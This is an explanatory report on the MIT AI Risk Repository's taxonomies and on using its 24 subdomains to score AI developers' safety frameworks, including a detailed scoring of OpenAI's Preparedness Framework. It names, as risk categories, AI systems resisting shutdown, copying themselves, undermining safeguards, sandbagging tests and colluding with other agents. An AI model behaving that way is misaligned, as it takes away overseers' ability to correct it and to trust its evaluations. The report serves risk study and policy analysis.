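# The MIT AI Risk Repository as a measure of how many risks frontier AI developers' safety frameworks cover

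## What is the repository, and what are the company documents it is used to judge?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of the harms that researchers have linked to artificial intelligence. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it with the University of Queensland and collaborators from KU Leuven, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the Sydney firm Harmony Intelligence. The first version went online in August 2024, and the journal *Patterns* published the paper describing the repository in 2026. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 source documents, which are earlier papers and reports, each with its own list or classification of AI risks.

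Researchers have since also used the repository to see which AI risks companies' safety frameworks leave out. Safety frameworks are policies that companies building the most capable AI models publish on how they will handle those models' most serious dangers. The repository sorts AI risks into 24 categories, so anyone can check a company's framework against each one.

### Why the team built it

By 2024 there were many lists of AI risks, but they did not share a vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one document refers to a model that leaks personal details from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. Psychologists call this the jingle-jangle fallacy, in which people use one word for two things or two words for one thing. It makes lists hard to compare, and it makes it hard for a company or an auditor to know what a given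 list has missed. Slattery and colleagues also complained from the outset that some developers' plans for reducing risk dealt with relatively few risks.

To address this, they collected the existing lists and sorted everything in them under one scheme. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. These searches, along with citations and expert advice, produced 17,288 records. Software that learns from a reader's choices put the most promising records first, and the team stopped after screening 7,945 of them. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts continued to suggest additions, and the team accepted 22 up to March 2025 and nine more by December 2025. Some of the project's web pages show lower totals because the repository grew in stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About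 Us* page still lists more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 source documents, which is consistent with the March 2025 tally.

The team wanted lists that covered many kinds of risk, so they left out documents about a single risk or industry. They also left out documents that weren't in English, for lack of resources. All but five of the 74 source documents appeared after 2020. About a third are peer-reviewed articles, another third are preprints, and the rest are reports and conference papers.

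### What a user finds in it

The repository has three parts, all presented on the project's main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The first is a database in a spreadsheet that anyone can copy. Each row lists one risk with the source document's title and authors, and usually a supporting quotation and page number, so users can trace any entry to its source. The other two parts are classifications. The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by how they come about, and the Domain Taxonomy sorts them by type of hazard or harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, such as "False or misleading information" and "Environmental harm". Raters use the 24 subdomains to judge company documents.

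The database's 1,725 entries overlap, so that count should not be read as the number of separate risks. A broad heading in a source document, such as "Privacy risks", is one entry, and a narrower item on leaking sensitive information is another. Different authors also often describe much the same risk, which is why the team could fit most of the entries into 24 subdomains.

The repository also has broad criteria for inclusion. Slattery and colleagues adopted a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, a scholarly association, under which a risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Both plagiarism and a pandemic meet that definition. The team did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so users can't tell from the repository which entries matter most. The team lists this omission among the repository's limitations.

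### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

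A summit in Seoul turned publishing safety frameworks from a practice of a few companies into an expectation. On 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Four more companies joined later.

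Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to assess its models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company must also set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep the risk below them, and describe what it will do if a model crosses one. It promises not to develop or deploy a model if no measure can keep the risk below the threshold. Other clauses cover internal accountability and openness towards governments and the public.

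The commitments are voluntary, and they neither define "severe" nor list the risks that a safety framework should cover, so each company decided these for itself. The signatories also affirmed some wider aims, including research on the societal risks of AI and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and audio. Those aims are in a separate passage on good practice, and the framework that each company promised to write concerns only severe risks.

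METR counted twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. More than half of the frameworks then in existence dated from that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned review of the evidence on advanced AI. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

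### What a safety framework contains

Most safety frameworks are a chain of "if-then" promises. Microsoft's, for example, starts from a short list of risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, meaning models that can act on their own, for instance by carrying out AI research. Other developers' lists are about as long and overlap heavily with it.

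For each area, the company then describes capability thresholds, which are what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger protection. Microsoft, for example, grades models from low to critical. A model is "high" for weapons if it gives meaningful help to an expert developing a novel weapon, or to someone with a moderate technical education trying to make a known one. Next, the company evaluates the model, ideally testing it hard enough to bring out everything it can do, and compares the results with the thresholds.

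If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who steals them run the model. Others limit what users can get out of it, for example by filtering requests and answers or monitoring use. A company may also promise to hold back a release, or stop development, until the safeguards are good enough. The last part, governance, covers who decides, who checks the decision, and how the company will revise the policy.

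METR went through the twelve frameworks and recorded which of these elements each one contained.

| Part | Element, and how many of the twelve contain it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds that trigger new protections: 9 |
| Evaluations | When and how often to test: 9; an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities: 7 |
| Safeguards | Limits on deployed models: 12; security for model weights: 11; conditions for halting deployment: 9; conditions for halting development: 8 |
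| Governance | Internal or external oversight: 12; a plan for updating the policy: 12 |

The twelve companies share a general design, but not all of them follow it fully. By METR's count, three of the twelve have no capability thresholds, so they lack the condition that an "if-then" commitment depends on.

These documents have begun to matter in law, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the European Union, a developer whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to submit a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. Elsewhere, most such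 measures are still voluntary, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Approaching legal deadlines have also led companies to revise their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as those dates drew near. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. The latest is version 3.4, but METR's December 2025 tally used version 2.2. Any judgement of a safety framework therefore applies to only one version and can go out of date within months.

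### Laying the checklist over the document

To produce a coverage count, a rater reads a company's safety framework, decides whether it addresses each of the repository's 24 subdomains, and counts the ones it does. The result is a number from 0 to 24.

Slattery and colleagues suggest a similar use for the repository. They recommend the 24 subdomains "as a checklist" for organisations reviewing the design of an AI system, and suggest that a company could show diligence to auditors by documenting how it handles each relevant one. They also counted the subdomains covered by each of their own source documents, which gives a baseline for comparison. Those documents were meant to classify AI risks broadly, but on average they cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20.

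In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues published *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, the best-known application of the repository to a company. They mapped the risks that OpenAI had singled out for evaluation onto the repository's 24 subdomains, and concluded that OpenAI's framework did not prioritize 21 of them for evaluation. Alexander Saeri is also an author of the repository paper.

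A coverage count measures a framework's breadth, not its quality. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI instead assessed how firmly and specifically each company commits itself to managing risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could raise its coverage count by adding one vague sentence on each missing subdomain, but that would do little to raise its SaferAI score.

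The count is disputed even as a measure of breadth. OpenAI wrote its framework for severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it describes the document as one part of a larger "safety stack". Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested two of its models for bias and false statements outside the framework. The count gives equal weight to all 24 risk categories, from environmental harm to weapons. It also depends on what a rater accepts as "addressing" a risk, since someone who accepts a promise of research will count more categories than someone who requires an evaluation.

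## How does the repository classify a risk?

A coverage count is only as reliable as the 24 subdomains it uses. Slattery and colleagues created them by sorting the risks in their source documents into an existing classification, which they rewrote whenever risks did not fit. They made choices at each stage, and several affect what a company's score means.

### Collecting the risks

The team searched for records whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". These terms are so common that the search returned a lot of irrelevant work, which is one reason 17,288 records led to so few source documents.

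Two authors screened the records. To check that they were applying the same criteria, they first judged the same 23 articles separately and agreed on 21. They then labelled a random sample of records by hand to train ASReview, the program that ranked the rest. They planned to stop once they had met four conditions: they had screened more than a tenth of all records, screened at least twice as many as they expected to be relevant, found nothing relevant in the last 50, and come across four papers they already knew to be important.

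Three of the stopping conditions were met, but one of the four key papers was still missing. The program had ranked it several thousand places further down, which the team attributed to a bug. They switched to a different learning model, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. They then rechecked records they had rejected for mistakes. Stopping rules of this kind aim to catch about 95% of the relevant work, so the search probably missed some eligible lists.

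The database search found only 21 of the first 43 source documents. The team found another 13 by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. All 31 later additions came from recommendations. The team accepted half of the 44 documents that people proposed up to March 2025, but only nine of the next 78, which may mean that few broad lists remain to be found.

Five authors then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, working individually and meeting to settle difficult cases. They kept the original wording and tried not to guess what a writer had meant. Documents that divide their subject into more risks therefore count for more in any percentage of "all risks in the repository". According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 new entries, roughly a third of the current total.

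### Revising a classification until it fits

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. ("Framework" here means a classification scheme, not a company's safety framework.) Researchers using this method choose the existing classification that best suits their purpose and try to place every item in it. They then look for common themes among the items that don't fit, and add, merge or reword categories to make room for them. They repeat this until the categories can hold everything relevant.

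Starting from an existing classification is faster than inventing categories from nothing, and the result tends to be more coherent. The drawback, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that the existing classification influences how the researchers see the risks. Some of its category boundaries, which its creators drew for their own reasons, remain in the final version.

The team soon found that it needed two taxonomies, because the source documents contained two kinds of list. Some described how a risk comes about, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others described particular hazards and harms, such as misuse or privacy leaks. A privacy leak can happen by mistake or on purpose, so neither kind of heading fits inside the other. The team classified the entries under both taxonomies.

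### The Causal Taxonomy

The team began its classification of causes with Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which was simple and widely cited. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described eight pathways based on whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or through changes in the system itself. For example, someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain is on the "post-deployment, on purpose" pathway.

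Three authors tried this classification on a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad because it kept overlapping with intention and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer objected that "actor" blurred the difference between agents and tools, since people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor, and the team changed it to "entity". The team also cut the options under each heading to two clear ones and an "other".

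| Factor | Level | Meaning | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system leads to the risk | 42% |
| | Human | A decision or action by people leads to it | 38% |
| | Other | Something else leads to it, or the text is ambiguous | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
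| | Other | The text does not make the intention clear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk arises before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk arises after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The text gives no clear time, or covers both | 25% |

A risk can count as "intentional" without a malicious person, because the goal can belong to the AI system. If a system resists being switched off so that it can finish its task, the risk counts as intentional with AI as the entity. The team took "deployment" to mean use by end users, not by the developers alone. Harm from a model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory would therefore be pre-deployment, no matter how capable the model is or how long the company has used it.

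The codes follow the wording of the source document, so small differences in phrasing can change a risk's code. Under the team's guidance for coders, a system that someone deliberately designs to be biased is an intentional risk, and one that turns out biased because its training data were incomplete is an unintentional risk. The statement that AI "may have unfair bias" could mean either, so it goes under "other".

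The most common combination of the three factors is a human acting intentionally after deployment, which accounts for 18% of all entries. The second most common, at 14%, is an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment. Humans acting intentionally before deployment account for only 2%.

In the 2024 edition of the paper, which drew on 43 source documents, 51% of risks had AI as the entity and 34% had humans. That gap of 17 percentage points has shrunk to four now that the repository draws on 74 documents. The figures reflect how writers on AI risk tend to present their subject, not how often each kind of harm happens. Slattery and colleagues similarly note that whether 13% is too little attention for pre-deployment risks depends on how frequent and severe those risks are. But they worry that heavy attention to deployed systems could lead people to miss dangers that arise during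 development.

### The Domain Taxonomy

To classify hazards and harms, the team started from Weidinger and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), whose lead author worked at DeepMind. The taxonomy groups 20 risks into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Weidinger and colleagues labelled half of the risks as already observed and half as anticipated.

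One author, Alexander Saeri, tried to place 100 risks from the database in this scheme. The risks that most often did not fit involved AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers or weak regulation. The original scheme mainly covered what a chatbot says to its user, which has little to do with the first two kinds of risk. The team added a seventh area for system safety and several new subdomains elsewhere. Saeri coded another 100 risks, and the team then reworded labels that applied only to language models and added AI welfare. Finally, he coded the remaining 577, the other authors commented, and the team wrote a short definition for each subdomain.

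The taxonomy started with Weidinger's 20 subdomains, grew to 24 in the first revision and fell to 22 in the second. One draft had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which the next draft removed. The final version puts most of those risks under cyberattacks and weapons, because people decide to use the weapons. The last change before publication split "AI pursuing its own goals" in two, to separate what a system does from what it is able to do, which brought the total to 23.

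The repository had 23 subdomains in December 2024, according to its *Repository Updates* (2024). The next edition, released in April 2025 with 65 source documents and 1,612 risks, added a 24th on multi-agent risks, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. These risks arise when several AI systems interact. Systems with a shared aim may fail to coordinate, systems with different aims may come into conflict, and systems that people want to keep apart may collude. In one experiment that Slattery and colleagues describe, some driving models had learned American customs for giving way to an ambulance and others had learned Indian ones. They blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing it.

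Scores out of 23 and scores out of 24 are both still in use. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, describes the taxonomy as having 23 categories. A company whose document covers the same categories on both lists would score a slightly lower percentage on the longer one.

The paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps the two numbers. The table uses the paper's numbers. Its last column gives the share of source documents that mention each subdomain, and the rows in italics give the share for each whole domain.

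| Subdomain | What it covers | Source documents |
|---|---|---|
| *1 Discrimination & toxicity* | | *70%* |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI treats or portrays people unfairly because of race, gender or similar traits | 63% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI shows users hateful, violent, illegal or sexual material, or encourages harmful acts | 33% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | AI works less well for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages | 16% |
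| *2 Privacy & security* | | *67%* |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI leaks personal or confidential information, or works it out from other data | 56% |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers exploit weaknesses in an AI system, its software tools or its hardware | 34% |
| *3 Misinformation* | | *47%* |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI gives people wrong information by accident | 37% |
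| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI content leaves people without a shared picture of the facts | 16% |
| *4 Malicious actors & misuse* | | *73%* |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People use AI for mass propaganda, spying or censorship | 51% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People use AI to attack computer systems, or to make or use weapons | 60% |
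| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, impersonate, blackmail or humiliate others | 37% |
| *5 Human-computer interaction* | | *52%* |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI too much or become emotionally dependent on it | 33% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand over important decisions to AI and lose control or skills | 34% |
| *6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms* | | *77%* |
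| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | A few companies or states gain most of the power and wealth that AI brings | 41% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | AI replaces workers or makes their jobs worse | 44% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI-made work undercuts artists, writers and other creators | 32% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Companies or states race to build AI and neglect safety | 21% |
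| 6.5 Governance failure | Laws and oversight fail to keep up with AI | 27% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Data centres and hardware use up energy, water and rare metals | 38% |
| *7 AI system safety, failures & limitations* | | *78%* |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | An AI system acts against what its designers or users want | 49% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | An AI system has abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as deception, hacking or copying itself | 26% |
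| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | An AI system makes mistakes or breaks down in unfamiliar conditions | 56% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People can't explain how an AI system reached its answer | 30% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People mistreat AI systems that may be able to feel | 3% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems that interact come into conflict, collude or set off chains of failures | 7% |

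The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, or 87%, in this taxonomy.

### Risks that belong in two places

The levels of the Causal Taxonomy are mutually exclusive, so each risk has exactly one entity, one intent and one timing. The subdomains, however, overlap. Slattery and colleagues give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or malicious actors. In such cases, the coder chose the subdomain that seemed most relevant, and usually only one person made that decision.

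Three examples show how the two taxonomies work together. The codes are the ones that the definitions point to.

| Risk | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool learns from past decisions and turns away qualified women | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 1.1 |
| A scammer clones the voice of someone's daughter and asks for money | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 4.3 |
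| A terrorist follows a chatbot's instructions to make a biological weapon | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 4.2, but 7.2 also fits |

The hiring tool and the voice scam are easy to classify. The biological weapon is harder. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI to develop weapons, while 7.2 covers AI systems with capabilities that could lead to mass harm, including weapons development. The definition of 7.2 also allows for harm caused through malicious people. The terrorist in the example could not succeed unless the chatbot had the dangerous capability, so the event involves both subdomains.

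The choice between 4.2 and 7.2 often depends on whether a writer makes the person or the AI the subject of the sentence. Slattery and colleagues' description of 4.2 draws on Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which warns that AI with expert knowledge of bioengineering could help more people design new bioweapons. Their description of 7.2 draws on Shevlane and colleagues' *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which warns that a model might guide a human collaborator through making a weapon, step by step. The two dangers are nearly the same, but the Causal Taxonomy reflects the difference in emphasis. The entity is a human in 76% of the entries under 4.2 and an AI system in 90% of those under 7.2.

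The overlap between subdomains matters more for company documents than for the database. A database entry is usually a phrase or a sentence, and the coder had to pick one subdomain for it. A safety framework may spend several pages on biological weapons, covering what the model can do, who might use it, and how the company will stop them. One rater could reasonably credit those pages to 4.2 alone and another to both 4.2 and 7.2. Their coverage counts would then differ by one even though they read the document the same way.

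Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 also overlap somewhat, because an AI system that pursues its own goals may need dangerous capabilities to achieve them. The description of 7.3 includes systems that fail when an attacker gives them misleading input, which would also fit 2.2.

### Why raters score companies on subdomains

The Domain Taxonomy suits this kind of scoring partly because safety frameworks are also organised by hazard, so a rater can compare their categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, with its subdomains. From its launch, journalists saw the list as a way to find gaps. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported at the time that most of the frameworks meant to help organisations use AI safely were missing key risks.

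The Causal Taxonomy would hardly distinguish one document from another, because almost any document of reasonable length would score close to the maximum. Of the 74 source documents, 70 mention at least one risk from AI decisions and 65 mention at least one from human decisions. Intentional risks appear in 65, unintentional ones in 64, and post-deployment risks in 69. Only pre-deployment risks, which appear in 46, usefully separate the documents. The number of subdomains per document varies far more.

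Still, a rater who used only the subdomains would miss distinctions that the Causal Taxonomy could capture. For example, one company might filter users' requests for malicious code, which guards against a human who acts intentionally after release. Another might guard against its own model breaking into an outside computer during a test, where the entity is AI and the timing is pre-deployment. Both companies might get credit for "cyber", although the first company's filter does nothing about the second risk.

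Timing could be especially informative for frontier developers, since the Seoul commitments also cover the period before release. For each subdomain that a safety framework covers, a rater could record whose actions the company has in mind, whether it expects harm by design or by accident, and whether its safeguards start before or after release. Users can already filter the repository's entries this way, and Slattery and colleagues suggest combining the two taxonomies to compare, for instance, discrimination that starts in the training data with discrimination that appears in use. The result would be harder to sum up than a number out of 24, and it would require more judgement from the rater because companies often leave these details vague.

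### How the source documents score on the same list

The median source document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. This figure excludes two documents that contain no risks the team could code. None of the 74 documents covers all 24 subdomains. A 2024 catalogue of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues, written to support technical standards for general-purpose AI, covers the most, with 20. An article on harm to animals covers only environmental harm.

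Five subdomains appear in more than half of the source documents: discrimination; weapons and cyberattacks; privacy; lack of robustness; and large-scale disinformation and surveillance. The least common are AI welfare, which appears in two documents (3%), and multi-agent risks, which appear in five (7%). Only a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues includes both. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both that taxonomy and the repository.

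These figures are a useful baseline for judging gaps in a company's safety framework. Almost every author in the field, including those who tried to list AI risks as broadly as they could, has left out AI welfare, so a company that omits it is following common practice. Most of those authors included privacy and discrimination, so a company that omits either needs a reason other than common practice, such as a deliberately narrow scope.

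The scope of a source document also affects how many of the 24 subdomains it covers. Shevlane and colleagues, writing only about extreme risks, cover 2 (4.2 and 7.2). Hendrycks and colleagues cover 6 in their overview of catastrophic risks, and Chin's 2025 analysis of catastrophic risks covers 5. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose models, covers 9.

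## What did researchers find when they scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

Coggins and colleagues gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework credit for 3 of the 24 subdomains. The source documents' average of 8 is only a rough comparison because the two teams counted differently. Slattery and colleagues counted a subdomain if a source document described any risk in it, while Coggins and colleagues counted one only if OpenAI called for evaluation of such a risk.

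The six researchers, five of them at the Australian National University, studied version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. They asked which risks OpenAI had prioritized for evaluation and how far the framework would lead the company to reduce them. They used the repository only for the first question, and chose it because it was recent and thorough and seemed credible to people who work on AI safety.

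### What OpenAI promised to evaluate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) centres on three "tracked categories", the risk areas that the company promises to measure most closely. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches "High". For a model that reaches "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development.

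| Tracked category | What a "High" model can do | What a "Critical" model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
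| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer for each of them would have in 2024 | Automate AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI also lists five "research categories", which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all of its criteria for tracking, for example because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern models that escape human control or mislead their testers: acting for long periods without direction, copying themselves and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", or behaving differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for these categories, but it promises to work out how the harm could happen,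 develop tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI removed it from version 2 because it judged that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor released models for violations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

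### The scale

Coggins and colleagues took their scale from affordance theory, which began in psychology to describe what objects make possible for the people who use them. A football, for example, makes a game possible only for someone who finds it, knows how to play and has others to play with. Jenny Davis, a co-author of the paper, had earlier developed a version of the theory that grades how strongly an object pushes people towards an action. Researchers have mostly applied such ideas to physical things and software, but Coggins and colleagues applied Davis's version to a company policy.

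Their scale has four main steps. A document "allows" an action if nothing in it hinders the action, and "encourages" an action if it makes the action easier or more attractive. It "requests" an action if it calls for it but lets people decline, and "demands" an action only if people can't avoid the requirement. The scale also has terms for documents that discourage or block an action, but the mapping doesn't use them.

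We learn little about OpenAI in particular from the top and bottom steps. Coggins and colleagues found that the framework demands no evaluation, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and partly because OpenAI's chief executive decides who carries out the evaluations and with what resources. The first reason applies to every voluntary policy that a company posts online. At the bottom step, even a document unrelated to AI would "allow" evaluation of all 24 subdomains. The useful distinction is between subdomains where OpenAI calls for evaluation, those where it calls only for research, and those where it calls for neither.

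This also means that the claim in the paper's title, that the framework guarantees no mitigation, does not depend on the mapping. If OpenAI had called for evaluation in all 24 subdomains, Coggins and colleagues would still have found no guarantee of mitigation.

### The result

| Subdomain | Rating | Basis in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Requests some evaluation | Tracked categories for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity |
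| 6.5 Governance failure | Requests some evaluation | A warning, under AI self-improvement, that new risks could outpace OpenAI's oversight |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Requests some evaluation | Tracked category for AI self-improvement |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Requests some research | A clause on changing safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Requests some research | Research on models that go "rogue" |
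| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Requests some research | Coggins and colleagues give none |
| The other 18: 1.1–1.3, 2.1, 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1, 4.3, 5.1, 5.2, 6.1–6.3, 6.6, 7.4–7.6 | Allows evaluation | None |

Coggins and colleagues count 21 subdomains that OpenAI "deprioritises", made up of the three with research and the 18 with neither research nor evaluation. The 18 include every subdomain in four domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction.

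OpenAI does test for some of the risks rated "allows evaluation". Coggins and colleagues list 13 kinds of evaluation for its o3 and o4-mini models, including tests for bias and false statements, and several of the 13 clearly belong to subdomains that the table rates this way. They argue that the framework gives no specific guidance on safeguards for these risks, so OpenAI has not committed in this document to act on the results.

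### How three tracked categories became three subdomains

OpenAI's three tracked categories earned credit in three subdomains. Two of the categories, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, share a single credit because both belong in subdomain 4.2. The third, AI self-improvement, earned credit in both 6.5 and 7.2.

The credit for 6.5 is generous. It rests on OpenAI's explanation that a Critical level of self-improvement would be dangerous because AI research could speed up so much that "our current oversight practices" would no longer catch new risks. The repository's definition of 6.5 also mentions oversight that fails to keep pace, alongside inadequate regulation. But OpenAI's evaluations measure how much a model speeds up AI research, not whether governments or OpenAI's own managers can keep up. A stricter rater could have left 6.5 at "allows" and counted two subdomains.

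For 7.2, on the other hand, Coggins and colleagues counted fewer of OpenAI's evaluations than they could have. The repository's definition covers many dangerous capabilities, including deception, persuasion, weapons development, cyber-offence and AI development. The researchers state in a note that, of these, OpenAI calls for evaluating only AI development. But OpenAI also tests whether its models can help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The researchers seem to have put those tests under 4.2 and not counted them again, even though they counted self-improvement twice. This doesn't affect the score, because 7.2 gets credit either way, but it makes OpenAI's coverage of dangerous capabilities look thinner than it is.

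### Partial credit for weapons

Subdomain 4.2 is an example of why all six ratings above "allows" include the word "some". The repository defines it as covering cyber weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI calls for evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but only for research on nuclear and radiological weapons. They found that it calls for neither evaluation nor research on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

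Even the credit for chemical weapons needs a qualification, because OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them to judge the whole biological and chemical category. Its reason is that biological threats could be worse. OpenAI says it moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked categories because much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so no one can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons.

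A single rating can't show these differences. A company that evaluated only cyberattacks would get the same "requests some evaluation" rating for 4.2 as one that evaluated every weapon on the list except explosives.

### The credit for loosening safeguards

The strangest rating is for 6.4, competitive dynamics. The credit comes from a section of the framework called "Marginal risk". OpenAI considers there what it would do if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Its reasoning is that its own precautions would then do less to reduce the world's total risk. It could therefore adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

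- rigorously confirms that the competitor has done this;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to back up that claim.

Fortune reported that, after the change, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

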